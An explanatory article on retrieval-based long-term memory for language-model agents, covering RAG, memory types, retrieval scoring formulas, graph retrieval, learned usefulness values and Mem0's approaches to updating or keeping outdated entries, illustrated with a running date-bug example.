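# Long-term memory through retrieval in self-improving language-model agents

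## What is retrieval-based memory, and why does an agent need it?

Retrieval-based memory is a collection of text or code outside a language model, together with a program that searches it and adds what it finds to the model's input. Researchers use it mainly in agents, which are language models that a program runs in a loop. The model reads an observation, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a test, receives the result, and continues until the task ends. The model is called the agent's backbone model. The program around it, including its prompts, tools, control flow and memory code, is the scaffold, which many engineers call the harness.

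Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on Monday to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. The agent opens thirty files, works out that one helper function assumes the wrong time zone, and corrects the code that calls it. It also discovers that the tests need a certain environment variable to run. On Tuesday the developer opens a new session and reports a second bug involving the same helper. Without a memory, the agent lists the directories again, opens the same files, and has to rediscover that the tests need the variable. Monday's correction is still in the repository, but the agent has lost what it learned about where to look and how to check the result.

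Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described the same problem in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, writing that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". *PROJECTMEM* (2026), which proposes a memory for coding agents, cites a study of failed GitHub pull requests (code changes submitted for review) in which agents often applied the same fix again without testing it properly. Forgetting between sessions could explain this repetition, but an agent can also repeat itself within a single session.

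### Why nothing carries over

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next, which is why *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models "stateless".

An agent appears to remember within a session because the scaffold sends a record of the session with every new call to the model. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes this in a small research prototype called Ark. Ark keeps a list of the tools it has run, with their arguments and outputs. It builds each request to the model from that list and also uses the list to avoid repeating actions. Ark stores the list in the computer's main memory, so it disappears when the program ends. Ark's developers suggest extending Ark to save the list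 to disk and load it again.

Saving everything is easy, but the model may not be able to read it all, because its context window, the text it can take in during one call, is limited. The engineer Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fills up, that performance declines well before it is full, and that no window expected soon would hold a 24-hour run. An agent therefore needs a way to select which saved text to put back into the window.

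An experiment in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) suggests that the selection matters. A coding agent implemented a series of requirements, and the experiment measured how often it reused functions it had written earlier. The reuse rate was 30.0% with no memory and 29.2% with the complete source code of every earlier submission pasted in. A short note listing only the interfaces of the earlier functions, that is, how to call them, did raise reuse. However, the note also encouraged the agent to reuse code, which the pasted source did not, so the selection alone may not explain the difference.

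The note also had a drawback. Agents with it opened 13.5 files per turn, compared with 27.7 for agents without any memory. Because they looked at less, they found only 35.1% of the relevant code already in the repository, compared with 55.5%. An agent with notes from an earlier session will probably go straight to the places they mention. That saves work when the notes cover what it needs, but otherwise the agent may miss something a fresh search would have found.

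### From a fixed library to a store the agent writes

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching an outside store and adding the results to the model's input before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split the December 2018 Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, a retriever selected a few passages, and a generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, wrote an answer from the question and those passages. On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, the system matched the reference answer exactly for 44.5% of the questions. The best comparable score for T5, an 11-billion-parameter model that answered from its weights alone, was 36.6%.

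Lewis and colleagues called the generator's weights "parametric memory" and the collection of passages "non-parametric memory". To test whether they could update the system by changing only the passages, they listed 82 world-leader posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the system who held each post, and swapped its copy of Wikipedia without any further training. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Replacing the passages was therefore enough to change the system's answers, though about three in ten were wrong even with the right copy.

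In the original system, the researchers trained the generator and the part of the retriever that encodes questions, but left the store unchanged. With agent memory, the backbone model usually stays fixed and the store grows as the agent writes to it. Lewis and colleagues described their store as "human-writable", meaning that a person could update the system's knowledge by editing text. In an agent with its own memory, the agent does much of that editing.

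Wikipedia exists whether or not anyone asks the system a question, whereas an agent's store contains only what its own work has produced. What the agent does on Monday affects what it records, which affects what it reads on Tuesday and then what it does and records next. A good observation can therefore help many times, but a mistake can also be repeated. If the agent wrongly concludes on Monday that the helper function is correct, that claim can come back as advice without anyone having checked it. The scaffold also needs rules for what to record and what to discard, which a question-answering system with a fixed library doesn't need.

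In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction. In their account, classical RAG gives a model access to static sources, while agent memory takes in new information from the agent's own actions and the feedback it receives. They also acknowledge that the distinction has blurred. Researchers test some "agent memory" systems on ordinary questions about documents, and some systems labeled RAG refine their own stores over time. When classifying a particular system, it is useful to ask who writes to the store and whether what they write is kept for the next task.

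*CoReMem* (2026) shows how a lesson could survive from one task to the next, in a case similar to the one above. After finishing a task in the flake8-simplify repository, an agent saves a memory containing a location to look at and a check to run. On the next task in the same repository, it uses the location at step 1 and the check at step 6, and skips the exploration it would otherwise start with. The step counts are illustrative, and the model had received extra training to act on such memories, so the example explains the mechanism but does not measure what a model without that training would do.

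### Four kinds of memory

The terms for different kinds of memory come from psychology. Psychologists distinguish working memory, which holds what a person is using at the moment, from several kinds of long-term memory. In 1972, Endel Tulving separated episodic memory (particular experiences) from semantic memory (general facts), and later work added procedural memory (skills and habits).

AI researchers built these distinctions into cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is the arrangement of an agent's memory, decision procedure and actions. The standard example is Soar, which began in 1983 as John Laird's thesis work. Its procedural memory holds if-then rules. On each cycle, Soar compares the rules' conditions with the contents of its working memory, uses the matching rules to propose and rank possible actions, and carries out the best one. It stores facts in semantic memory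 and records of its past behaviour in episodic memory, and rules can retrieve from either. Such systems needed a lot of hand-written knowledge and could handle only problems that logical statements can describe.

Sumers and colleagues proposed that a language model could do much of what the hand-written rules did, and that the rest of the cognitive architecture would still be useful. Their framework, CoALA, applies the four kinds of memory to language-model agents. In these agents, the cognitive architecture is in effect the structure of the scaffold.

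| Kind of memory | What it holds | Example from the date bug |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Information in use for the current decision | Tuesday's bug report, the open file and the current plan |
| Episodic | Records of earlier experience | Monday's sequence of searches, edits and test results |
| Semantic | Knowledge about the world or the agent | "The date helper assumes UTC" |
| Procedural | Knowledge of how to act | A script that sets the variable and runs the tests |

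Working memory in CoALA is a data structure that the scaffold keeps between calls. The scaffold builds each prompt from part of it, so working memory is not quite the same as the context window. Procedural memory is the broadest of the four, because it includes both the model's weights and the agent's code. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory much riskier than writing to episodic or semantic memory, because new code can introduce bugs or let an agent get around what its designers intended.

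CoALA became the usual reference for discussing agent memory, but it describes what memory contains better than how to maintain it. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that the framework has no separate update rules for semantic and episodic memory. It argues that a factual claim should stand until better evidence replaces it, while the record of an experience should fade unless the agent turns it into something more durable. For example, if someone corrects the date helper on Wednesday, the entry "the date helper assumes UTC" becomes false, and an agent that trusts it will introduce a new bug. The record that the helper assumed UTC on Monday remains true, though it may no longer be worth keeping.

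*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) categorizes memory differently. It uses "experiential memory" for repair attempts, failures, debugging records and the strategies an agent draws from them, and "semantic memory" for evidence retrieved from the repository. A general lesson from Monday would be experiential memory under these definitions, but might be semantic memory under CoALA's. Such differences in labeling rarely affect how a system runs.

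### The loop in symbols

A few symbols make it easier to say exactly what an agent carries from one task to the next. Let *q* be the task, *o* the current observation, *h* the history of the session so far and *M* the memory store, the persistent collection of entries outside the model's weights. An entry is one item in it, such as a fact, an episode, a lesson or a piece of code. At a given step the agent does two things:

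*c* = *R*(*M*, *o*, *q*)

*a* = *π*(*o*, *h*, *q*, *c*)

The retrieval procedure *R* searches the store in light of the observation and the task, and returns some content *c*. The policy *π*, which is the backbone model together with the scaffold that prompts it and interprets its output, then chooses the action *a*. The environment responds with a new observation and the cycle repeats. When the task ends, it leaves a trajectory *τ*, the record of observations, actions and outcome, and an update procedure *U* uses it to revise the store:

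*M′* = *U*(*M*, *τ*)

The next task begins with *M′* in place of *M*. For Tuesday's agent without memory, *c* is always empty and *h* starts empty too, so what happened on Monday doesn't affect how well it does. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, writing that without a way to record and reuse experience, "every episode leaves the agent unchanged".

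This is a simplified form of the notation in Hu and colleagues' survey, where the history enters through the observation and the update has two steps. The formation step turns raw output into candidate entries, and the evolution step merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and drops entries of little use. Some systems retrieve only once, at the start of a task, while others search again during it, and some write to the store before the task ends. *CoReMem* argues that one search at the start is not enough for coding, because the agent needs different information as the task unfolds. Tuesday's agent first needs the helper's location, and it needs the environment variable only when it runs the tests.

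### Four things that can change

When a report describes an agent as having improved through experience, the change may lie in any of four places.

- The entries. *M* becomes *M′* while everything else stays the same. The agent that saves "set the variable before running the tests" has changed in this way.
- The memory design, meaning the code and rules that decide how the agent writes, stores, retrieves and maintains entries. In the symbols above, these are *R* and *U*. *PROJECTMEM* offers an example of such a design. It keeps a log of issues, attempts, fixes, decisions and notes, to which the program only ever adds, and a later decision can explicitly retire an earlier one. People chose those rules; an agent that rewrote them would be changing its memory design.
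- The rest of the scaffold, such as prompts, tools and control flow. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* recounts how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context. The engineers responded by adding context resets to the harness, and left the model alone. They also warn that such fixes rest on assumptions about a model's weaknesses, which can go out of date when a better model arrives.
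- The weights of the backbone model, which only further training or direct editing can alter. Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off. Knowledge in the weights needs no search at the moment of use, but putting it there is expensive and can overwrite or distort what the model already knew. An outside store is easy to change and keeps old information in its original form, at the price of slower responses and searches that sometimes return irrelevant text.

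CoALA does not separate these cases in the same way, since it places the weights and all of the agent's code under procedural memory. The finer division is useful for interpreting experiments. An agent that has collected a thousand entries under fixed rules may know far more than before, but it still learns the way its designers specified. If a study retrains the model and adds a new memory at the same time, it is unclear which change caused a higher score. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, is one borderline case. It writes small programs for tasks in the game, saves them in a library and retrieves them later. These programs are code, but a fixed procedure stores and retrieves them, so adding one changes the entries and not the memory design.

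### The idea of a program that adds its own memory

The idea that a program could change its own architecture also predates language models. By 1986 Soar could write new rules into its procedural memory, which Sumers and colleagues describe as "effectively updating its source code". Eliezer Yudkowsky later coined the term "seed AI" for a system that can change its own architecture as well as learn new content.

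The CoALA framework allows a language-model agent to revise the procedures by which it retrieves, learns and makes decisions. In 2023, however, Sumers and colleagues knew of no language agent that learned a new retrieval procedure or rewrote its own procedures for learning or decision-making. Agents such as Voyager could add new skills for acting in their environment, but they did not change their own code in any other way. Sumers and colleagues thought that revising these other procedures could make agents much more adaptable, but warned that it might also stop them from working or from doing what people wanted.

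In 2024, Wikipedia's article on recursive self-improvement (the hypothetical process in which an AI system repeatedly designs a more capable successor) described a "seed improver", an initial program that could write code. According to the article, this program might modify its own cognitive architecture and, among other things, give itself long-term memory through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The description has since been removed. It is evidence that people were discussing the idea, but not that any program had carried it out. Experiments with agents that rewrite their own memory code followed in 2025 and 2026.

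## How does an agent find the right memory?

By the time Tuesday's agent receives the second bug report, its store might hold several hundred entries, but the prompt may have room for only five. The retrieval procedure *R* has to pick them. Designers have tried several methods, and each misses different entries.

### One lookup, step by step

A typical lookup goes through six steps.

1. Form a query. The scaffold can use the bug report as it stands, or ask a language model to turn it into search terms. In *CreaMem* (2026), a memory design for personal assistants, a model reads the question, picks three to six keywords and decides which of five separate stores to search.
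2. Search. A program compares the query with the entries and collects some candidates, often ten or twenty.
3. Rank. The program gives each candidate a score and sorts the list.
4. Select. It keeps the top few, up to a fixed number or a limit on length.
5. Insert. The scaffold pastes the selected entries into the prompt beside the task.
6. Answer. The model reads all of this and chooses an action.

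Mistakes in early steps are hard to fix later. For example, if the search in step 2 misses the note about the environment variable, ranking the results can't recover it.

### The original formula

Lewis and colleagues wrote the whole lookup as a probability. Let *x* be the input, *z* a passage from the store and *y* the answer. Then

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *P*(*z* | *x*) · *G*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where the sum runs over the *K* passages that the retriever ranks highest. *P*(*z* | *x*) is the probability the retriever assigns to passage *z* given the input. *G*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that the generator writes *y* after reading both the input and that passage. The generator writes one token at a time, so *G* is a product of token probabilities, each of which depends on the tokens before it.

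Suppose the retriever returns two passages with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If the generator produces the correct answer with probability 0.8 given the first passage and 0.1 given the second, the overall probability of a correct answer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

This version, RAG-Sequence, assumes that a single passage accounts for the whole answer. A second version, RAG-Token, recomputes the weighted sum for every token, so different passages can supply different parts of the answer. When RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue naming two Hemingway novels, one passage contributed most to the first title and another to the second.

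The retriever's probability comes from embeddings:

*P*(*z* | *x*) ∝ exp(**d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*))

Here **d**(*z*) is the embedding of the passage and **q**(*x*) is the embedding of the input. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and ∝ means that the system rescales the results to sum to one. The researchers trained the system only to make correct answers more probable, without telling it which passage was the right one. This pushed the query encoder towards passages that helped the system answer correctly.

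Agents usually don't compute the weighted sum. In the standard pipeline that Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is Grep All You Need?*, the scaffold pastes all the top results into one prompt, so the retrieval scores affect only which entries the model reads and in what order. The original system could also answer from its weights. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, it was still correct 11.8% of the time. An agent can rely less on its weights, because they contain no record of what happened on Monday.

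### Similarity and keywords

Most agent memories compare embeddings by cosine similarity:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

**u** and **v** are the embeddings of the query and the entry, and |**u**| is the length of **u**, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the direction, so the result lies between −1 and 1. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so the result is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The scaffold embeds each entry once, when it stores it, so at lookup time it only has to embed the query.

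Similarity search can match "wrong time zone" with "the helper assumes UTC", although the phrases share no words. It is worse at finding exact strings. *Cognis* (2026), which describes a memory system for conversational agents, notes that embedding search often misses names, dates and technical terms, because an embedding model places different words with similar meanings close together. An agent looking for a variable called TZ_DEFAULT may get notes about TZ_OFFSET instead.

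Keyword search works on the words themselves. The usual scoring rule, BM25, adds up a contribution from each query word *t*:

score = Σ IDF(*t*) · *f*(*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *b* · *L*/*A*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the entry, *L* is the entry's length and *A* is the average length of all entries. IDF(*t*), the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few entries contain, so "TZ_DEFAULT" counts for far more than "the". The constant *k*₁ controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and *b* controls how much the rule penalises long entries.

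Keyword search takes little compute, but good embedding models now beat it on ordinary questions. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) measured what share of the passages needed for a question appeared among the top five results. On average across five question sets, the keyword method BM25 found 55.1%, an embedding model from 2022 found 55.4%, and the much larger embedding model NV-Embed-v2 found 73.4%. The passages came largely from Wikipedia. The gap may be smaller for an agent's notes on code, because they contain far more exact identifiers.

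Many systems run both searches and merge the results. The scores themselves are not comparable, since BM25 has no upper limit and cosine similarity stops at 1. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only positions in the lists:

score(*d*) = Σ 1 / (*k* + rank(*d*))

The sum runs over the ranked lists, rank(*d*) is the position of entry *d* in each list, and *k* is a constant that reduces the advantage of first place. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, credits the rule to Cormack, Clarke and Buettcher and uses their value of 60 for *k*. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an entry ranked third on one list and seventh on the other scores 1/63 + 1/67 = 0.0308, while an entry ranked first on one and hundredth on the other scores 1/61 + 1/160 = 0.0226. The rule therefore favours entries that both searches rank fairly high,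 which can count against a note that only the keyword search could have found.

### Adding recency and importance

None of these scores depends on when the agent recorded an entry or how much it matters. *Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023) added both. The researchers built a simulated village of 25 characters, each driven by a language model and each with a growing list of observations, and scored every observation as follows:

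score = *α*₁ · recency + *α*₂ · importance + *α*₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the entry, so it halves about every 138 hours. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns when the agent stores the entry. The model gave 2 to "cleaning up the room" and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the current situation. The program rescales each score so that the lowest value among the entries becomes 0 and the highest 1. The weights *α* were all 1. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

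Suppose that someone corrects the date helper almost two weeks after the first bug, and that a day later the agent gets another bug report about dates. The store has three entries, with invented numbers:

| Entry | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The date helper assumes UTC" | 300 | 7 | 0.82 |
| B: "The date helper now reads the zone from the settings" | 24 | 6 | 0.78 |
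| C: "The tests need an environment variable" | 100 | 3 | 0.42 |

The recency values are 0.22, 0.89 and 0.61. Rescaling all three columns gives these scores:

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total | Total without recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.65 | 1.65 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

With recency the agent sees the current state of the helper first. Without it, the outdated entry comes out on top.

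The rule correctly ranks entry B above entry A only because the agent hasn't retrieved A recently. The rule measures recency from an entry's last retrieval, so if the agent had read A two hours ago, A would score 3.00 and B 2.38, and the false claim would rank first again. Recency is a rough substitute for knowing whether an entry is still true. Entry C ranks last even without recency because it has the lowest importance and relevance of the three, although the agent will need the variable as soon as it runs the tests.

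### When one entry is not enough

A task that depends on several entries is much harder for any of these methods. If a search independently finds each of three needed entries with probability 0.9, it finds all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. With five entries, the probability drops to 0.59.

Measured results can be much worse. An earlier paper from the Ohio State group, *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024), tested an embedding-based retriever called ColBERTv2 on questions that need more than one passage. On the question set MuSiQue, its top five results contained 49.2% of the needed passages on average, but all of them for only 16.1% of questions. Often only the first needed passage resembles the question. For example, one question is which county Erik Hort's birthplace is in. Similarity search easily finds the passage about Hort, which gives his birthplace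 as Montebello. The passage about Montebello is harder to find because it doesn't mention Hort and the question doesn't mention Montebello.

Graph retrieval stores such links explicitly. In HippoRAG, a language model reads each passage and extracts triples such as (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello). The phrases become nodes in a graph, and the relations become edges. The system also adds edges between phrases whose embeddings are nearly the same. At lookup, a model picks out the names in the question and the system finds the matching nodes. An algorithm called Personalized PageRank then spreads probability outwards from those nodes.

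*Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains this as a random walk that keeps returning to its starting point. In symbols,

**r** = *α***s** + (1 − *α*)**Wr**

The vector **s** divides the starting probability equally among the nodes named in the question, **W** moves probability from each node to its neighbours, and *α* is the chance of jumping back to the start at each step, which HippoRAG sets at 0.5. **r** gives the share of time that a very long walk would spend at each node. A passage scores well if it contains phrases whose nodes have a high share. Starting from two nodes favours the nodes between them. For a question about which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease, HippoRAG ranked Thomas Südhof first, while ColBERTv2 did not have him in its top three.

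A coding agent's memory graph might contain these two entries: the invoice exporter calls the date helper, and the date helper assumes UTC. A report of wrong dates on invoices resembles only the first entry, but the agent can follow the graph from there to the second.

HippoRAG's top five results included every passage needed for the answer on 75.7% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, compared with 37.1% for ColBERTv2. Those questions are built around named entities, which suits HippoRAG's method. The gain was smaller on MuSiQue, from 16.1% to 22.4%, and HippoRAG did slightly worse than ColBERTv2 on HotpotQA.

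The first version of HippoRAG also did badly on simple questions. It found 44.4% of the needed passages on Natural Questions, while plain embedding search with NV-Embed-v2 found 75.4%. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues traced the weakness to its reliance on names, which ignores most of a question's content. HippoRAG 2 adds whole passages to the graph as nodes, matches the question against complete triples, and has a language model remove irrelevant triples before the walk begins. It reached 78.0% on Natural Questions and also beat NV-Embed-v2 on MuSiQue, by 74.7% to 69.7%. The drawback is that a language model has to extract information from every passage as it enters the store. Most of the original system's errors came from this step, and the researchers had not yet tested that system on stores much larger than the benchmarks' roughly ten thousand passages each.

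### Letting the model search for itself

An agent can also find linked entries by searching more than once. For example, it might search for "invoice dates", read that the exporter calls the date helper, and then search for the helper by name. The scaffold only needs to offer search as a tool, just as it might offer a tool for opening files. *Learning to Remember* (2026) gives its agent separate tools for keyword search and embedding search, and the agent chooses between them. If the store is a database, the agent can write a query that filters entries by date or counts them, which similarity ranking can't do.

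The simplest tool of this kind is grep, which prints every line of a file that matches a pattern. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) describes GrepMem, a memory built around grep. The scaffold appends every message and tool result to a plain text log. When the context window is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from it. It can then search the complete log using patterns it writes itself. GrepMem uses no embeddings, and the system doesn't have to decide in advance which details will matter.

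The researchers tested GrepMem with a nine-billion-parameter model and a context window of about 33,000 tokens. In one test, the model read up to 968,000 tokens of records before seeing the questions. With GrepMem, it answered 95–97% of them correctly, while methods that kept only summaries or hid old tool results reached at most 21%. The questions ask for exact values and counts, for which pattern matching is ideal. The researchers had also trained the model's weights for each method, partly on synthetic data of the same kind, so a model without that training might search less well.

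Sen and colleagues compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long conversations, using ten combinations of model and scaffold. When search results went straight into the prompt, grep scored higher in all ten, by margins ranging from 1.7 percentage points (two questions) to 23.3. In their own scaffold, however, even the runs labelled grep only began with fifteen results from embedding search, so those scores reflect both methods.

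The scaffold mattered about as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in the researchers' scaffold and 76.7% in Claude Code. When the scaffold wrote search results to a file that the agent had to open, grep lost its lead in five of the ten combinations, and its score with GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. An agent that runs its own searches has to manage every step, and some agents do this poorly.

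Repeated searching also takes a lot of computation. In *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark for memory retrieval, an agent using grep ranked the relevant entries better than an embedding model combined with a second model that re-sorted its results. It led by about 5 points out of 100 on questions needing one entry and 8 points on questions needing several. But the agent used about 80,000 tokens for each simple question and 209,000 for each harder one, and relied on a much larger model. Grep also finds only text that matches the agent's search terms. If the entry says "UTC" and the agent searches for "time zone", it won't find the entry until it tries a term that matches.

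### Similar entries and useful entries

All of the scoring rules so far assume that an entry close to the task will help with it. Tuesday's bug report may be most similar to the record of a failed repair on the same helper. The agent could follow that record and repeat the failure, while the note about the environment variable would have let it test its work. Whether an entry helps becomes clear only after the agent has used it.

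Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, attach a number to each entry and adjust it according to results. The model's weights stay fixed. Each entry has three parts: the embedding of the task it came from, the experience itself, and a usefulness value *Q* that starts at 0. Retrieval has two phases. The first collects up to ten entries whose similarity to the new task exceeds a threshold. If none does, the agent works without memory. The second phase ranks the candidates by

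score = (1 − *λ*) · similarity + *λ* · *Q*

and inserts the top three or five. Before adding them, the program puts both quantities on a common scale by subtracting the candidates' average and dividing by their standard deviation. With *λ* at 0, only similarity counts. Zhang and colleagues got the best results at 0.5.

After the task, the environment returns a reward *r*, and the program updates every entry that it had inserted:

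*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*)

The learning rate *α* is 0.3. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, an entry's *Q* rises from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.51 when the entry is present at two successes. A failure then brings it down to about 0.06. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average value of *Q* approaches the entry's true expected reward if the model and the mix of tasks stay the same, a condition that no longer holds when the agent moves to a new project.

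The researchers tested MemRL on writing code (BigCodeBench), operating-system and database tasks, household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), and difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam). The agent first went through the same tasks ten times. In a separate test, the researchers froze the memory and gave the agent new tasks of every kind except the academic questions. The table shows success rates in per cent, where "similarity" means retrieval by embeddings alone.

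| Benchmark | Repeated: no memory | Repeated: similarity | Repeated: MemRL | New: no memory | New: similarity | New: MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 48.5 | 47.5 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.8 |
| Operating system | 67.4 | 69.0 | 78.8 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 74.6 |
| Database | 86.0 | 91.4 | 96.0 | 84.1 | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| ALFWorld | 77.7 | 88.7 | 94.9 | 83.6 | 95.0 | 97.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.7 | 43.0 | 57.0 | – | – | – |

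The columns for new tasks better show what the learned values add. On these tasks, MemRL beat similarity retrieval by two to three points on every benchmark. This lead is small, amounting to four tasks out of 140 on ALFWorld. On BigCodeBench, most of the 11-point gain over no memory disappeared when the tasks were new, so the agent had mainly learned about the tasks it repeated.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Zhang and colleagues call the effect "runtime memorization". The questions have little in common, and an agent that could use feedback only from its earlier attempts at the same question did equally well. They also gave the finished memory to another model, Qwen3-235B, whose score on the exam rose from 15.0% to 53.1%. They take this as a sign that the memory holds general problem-solving patterns, but the memory came from attempts at the same exam, so Qwen3-235B may largely have been reading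 worked solutions.

The learned values correlated with success. Tasks succeeded 21.5% of the time when the agent used entries with the lowest values, compared with 88.1% for the highest. About 12% of the entries in the top group were records of failures, which suggests that a record of a near miss can help the agent.

*CoEvo-Mem* (2026) merges keyword and embedding search results by their ranks, as in reciprocal rank fusion, and adds a term for each entry's rank by learned usefulness. Entries with equal usefulness share a rank, so this term doesn't arbitrarily favor some new, unused entries over others.

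Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in MemRL's update, which gives every inserted entry the same reward whether or not it helped. If the note about the environment variable leads to a successful repair, a useless note in the same prompt gains just as much. The program can distinguish the two only if later lookups retrieve one without the other.

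## What should an agent write down, and what should it discard?

MemRL's usefulness values can rank entries only after the agent has stored them. Before that, the update procedure *U* has to determine which parts of a conversation or task to store and what to do with existing entries. GrepMem avoids this choice by logging everything. Many other systems use a language model to choose, and their designers disagree about whether the model should also be able to change or delete old entries.

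### From a message to an entry

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design of the memory software that the company Mem0 sells for assistants and agents. Suppose the memory store contains the entry "The user lives in New York", and the user now writes that she has just moved to San Francisco. The original design processed such a message in four steps.

1. Extract. A language model reads the new message and the assistant's reply, together with the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation. It writes down the facts worth keeping, here "The user moved to San Francisco".
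2. Compare. An embedding search finds the ten entries most similar to each new fact.
3. Decide. The model reads the fact beside those ten entries and picks an operation. It can add the fact as a new entry, update an entry that the fact extends, delete an entry that the fact contradicts, or do nothing.
4. Apply. The program carries out the operation.

When someone moves from New York to San Francisco, the model should choose deletion. The published pseudocode, read literally, then removes the New York entry without adding one for San Francisco, so a working version needs a second operation to add it.

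The decision also depends on the search in step 2. If the New York entry is not among the ten results, the model won't detect the contradiction, and the store will end up with two home cities. The move also affects other entries. "The user's dentist is on 14th Street" doesn't contradict the new fact, so the model would probably keep it, and the assistant might later book an appointment in New York.

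Extracting facts from a conversation always loses some information. Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with about 200 questions each. The conversations averaged 26,000 tokens, and Mem0's entries for each averaged about 7,000. A second language model judged 66.9% of the answers correct with Mem0, compared with 72.9% when the answering model read the whole conversation. The best version of ordinary retrieval, which gave the answering model one or two pieces of the raw conversation, reached 61.0%. Mem0 therefore selected facts fairly well, but it left out some that were needed to answer the questions.

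The same experiment also tested ChatGPT's memory feature. The researchers pasted in the conversations and asked for dated memories, but most of the entries ChatGPT wrote had no dates. It answered only 21.7% of questions about time correctly, even though the answering model could read every entry. No search method can recover a date that the agent never wrote down. Mem0 had a commercial interest in the comparison, and people don't normally use ChatGPT this way, so the result is weak evidence about the product as a whole.

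### What happens to the old city

Mem0 has handled contradictions in three ways.

| Design | Entries after the move | What the agent can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete (2025) | San Francisco | Where the user lives now |
| Mark as invalid (2025, graph version) | New York, marked invalid; San Francisco | Where she lives now and where she lived before |
| Add only (2026) | New York and San Francisco, with dates | Both, if it picks the right entry for each question |

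Like HippoRAG, the graph version stored facts as triples, such as (user, lives in, New York). When a new triple conflicted with an old one, a language model could mark the old one as invalid but not remove it. This version scored 58.1% on LoCoMo's questions about time, slightly above the ordinary version's 55.5%. On questions that needed facts from several sessions, it scored 47.2%, below the ordinary version's 51.2%.

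In April 2026 Mem0 stopped updating and deleting memory entries. Its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that comparing each new fact with old entries was slow, and that updates and deletions sometimes destroyed information the agent later needed. For example, if a user mentions her "old neighborhood", an assistant that has deleted the fact that she lived in New York can't tell what she means. The new version calls the language model once to extract facts, removes duplicates, and stores the rest as separate entries.

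According to the migration guide in Mem0's *Platform* documentation, stores now keep growing, so developers who need to limit a store's size have to set expiry dates or delete entries themselves. The software also writes memories in the background, so a save request returns the status "pending", and an agent that searches immediately afterwards may miss the new entry.

The company reports that the new version scored 92.5 on LoCoMo, up from 71.4, and 94.4 on LongMemEval, another test of memory for conversations, up from 67.8. But the release also added keyword search and a way of linking entries about the same person or place, so the scores don't show how much the add-only rule contributed.

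The new version also stores what the assistant says, such as "I've booked your flight for March 3", and this change may matter more for agents. The old version often stored only what the user said. On questions about the assistant's own statements, the score rose from 46.4 to 98.2.

Keeping both cities moves the difficulty from writing to reading, because the agent then has to notice the dates and work out that the move replaced the earlier fact. As with the date helper, the outdated entry may match a question better than its replacement. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Storage to Experience* that outdated knowledge often fails without any visible sign.

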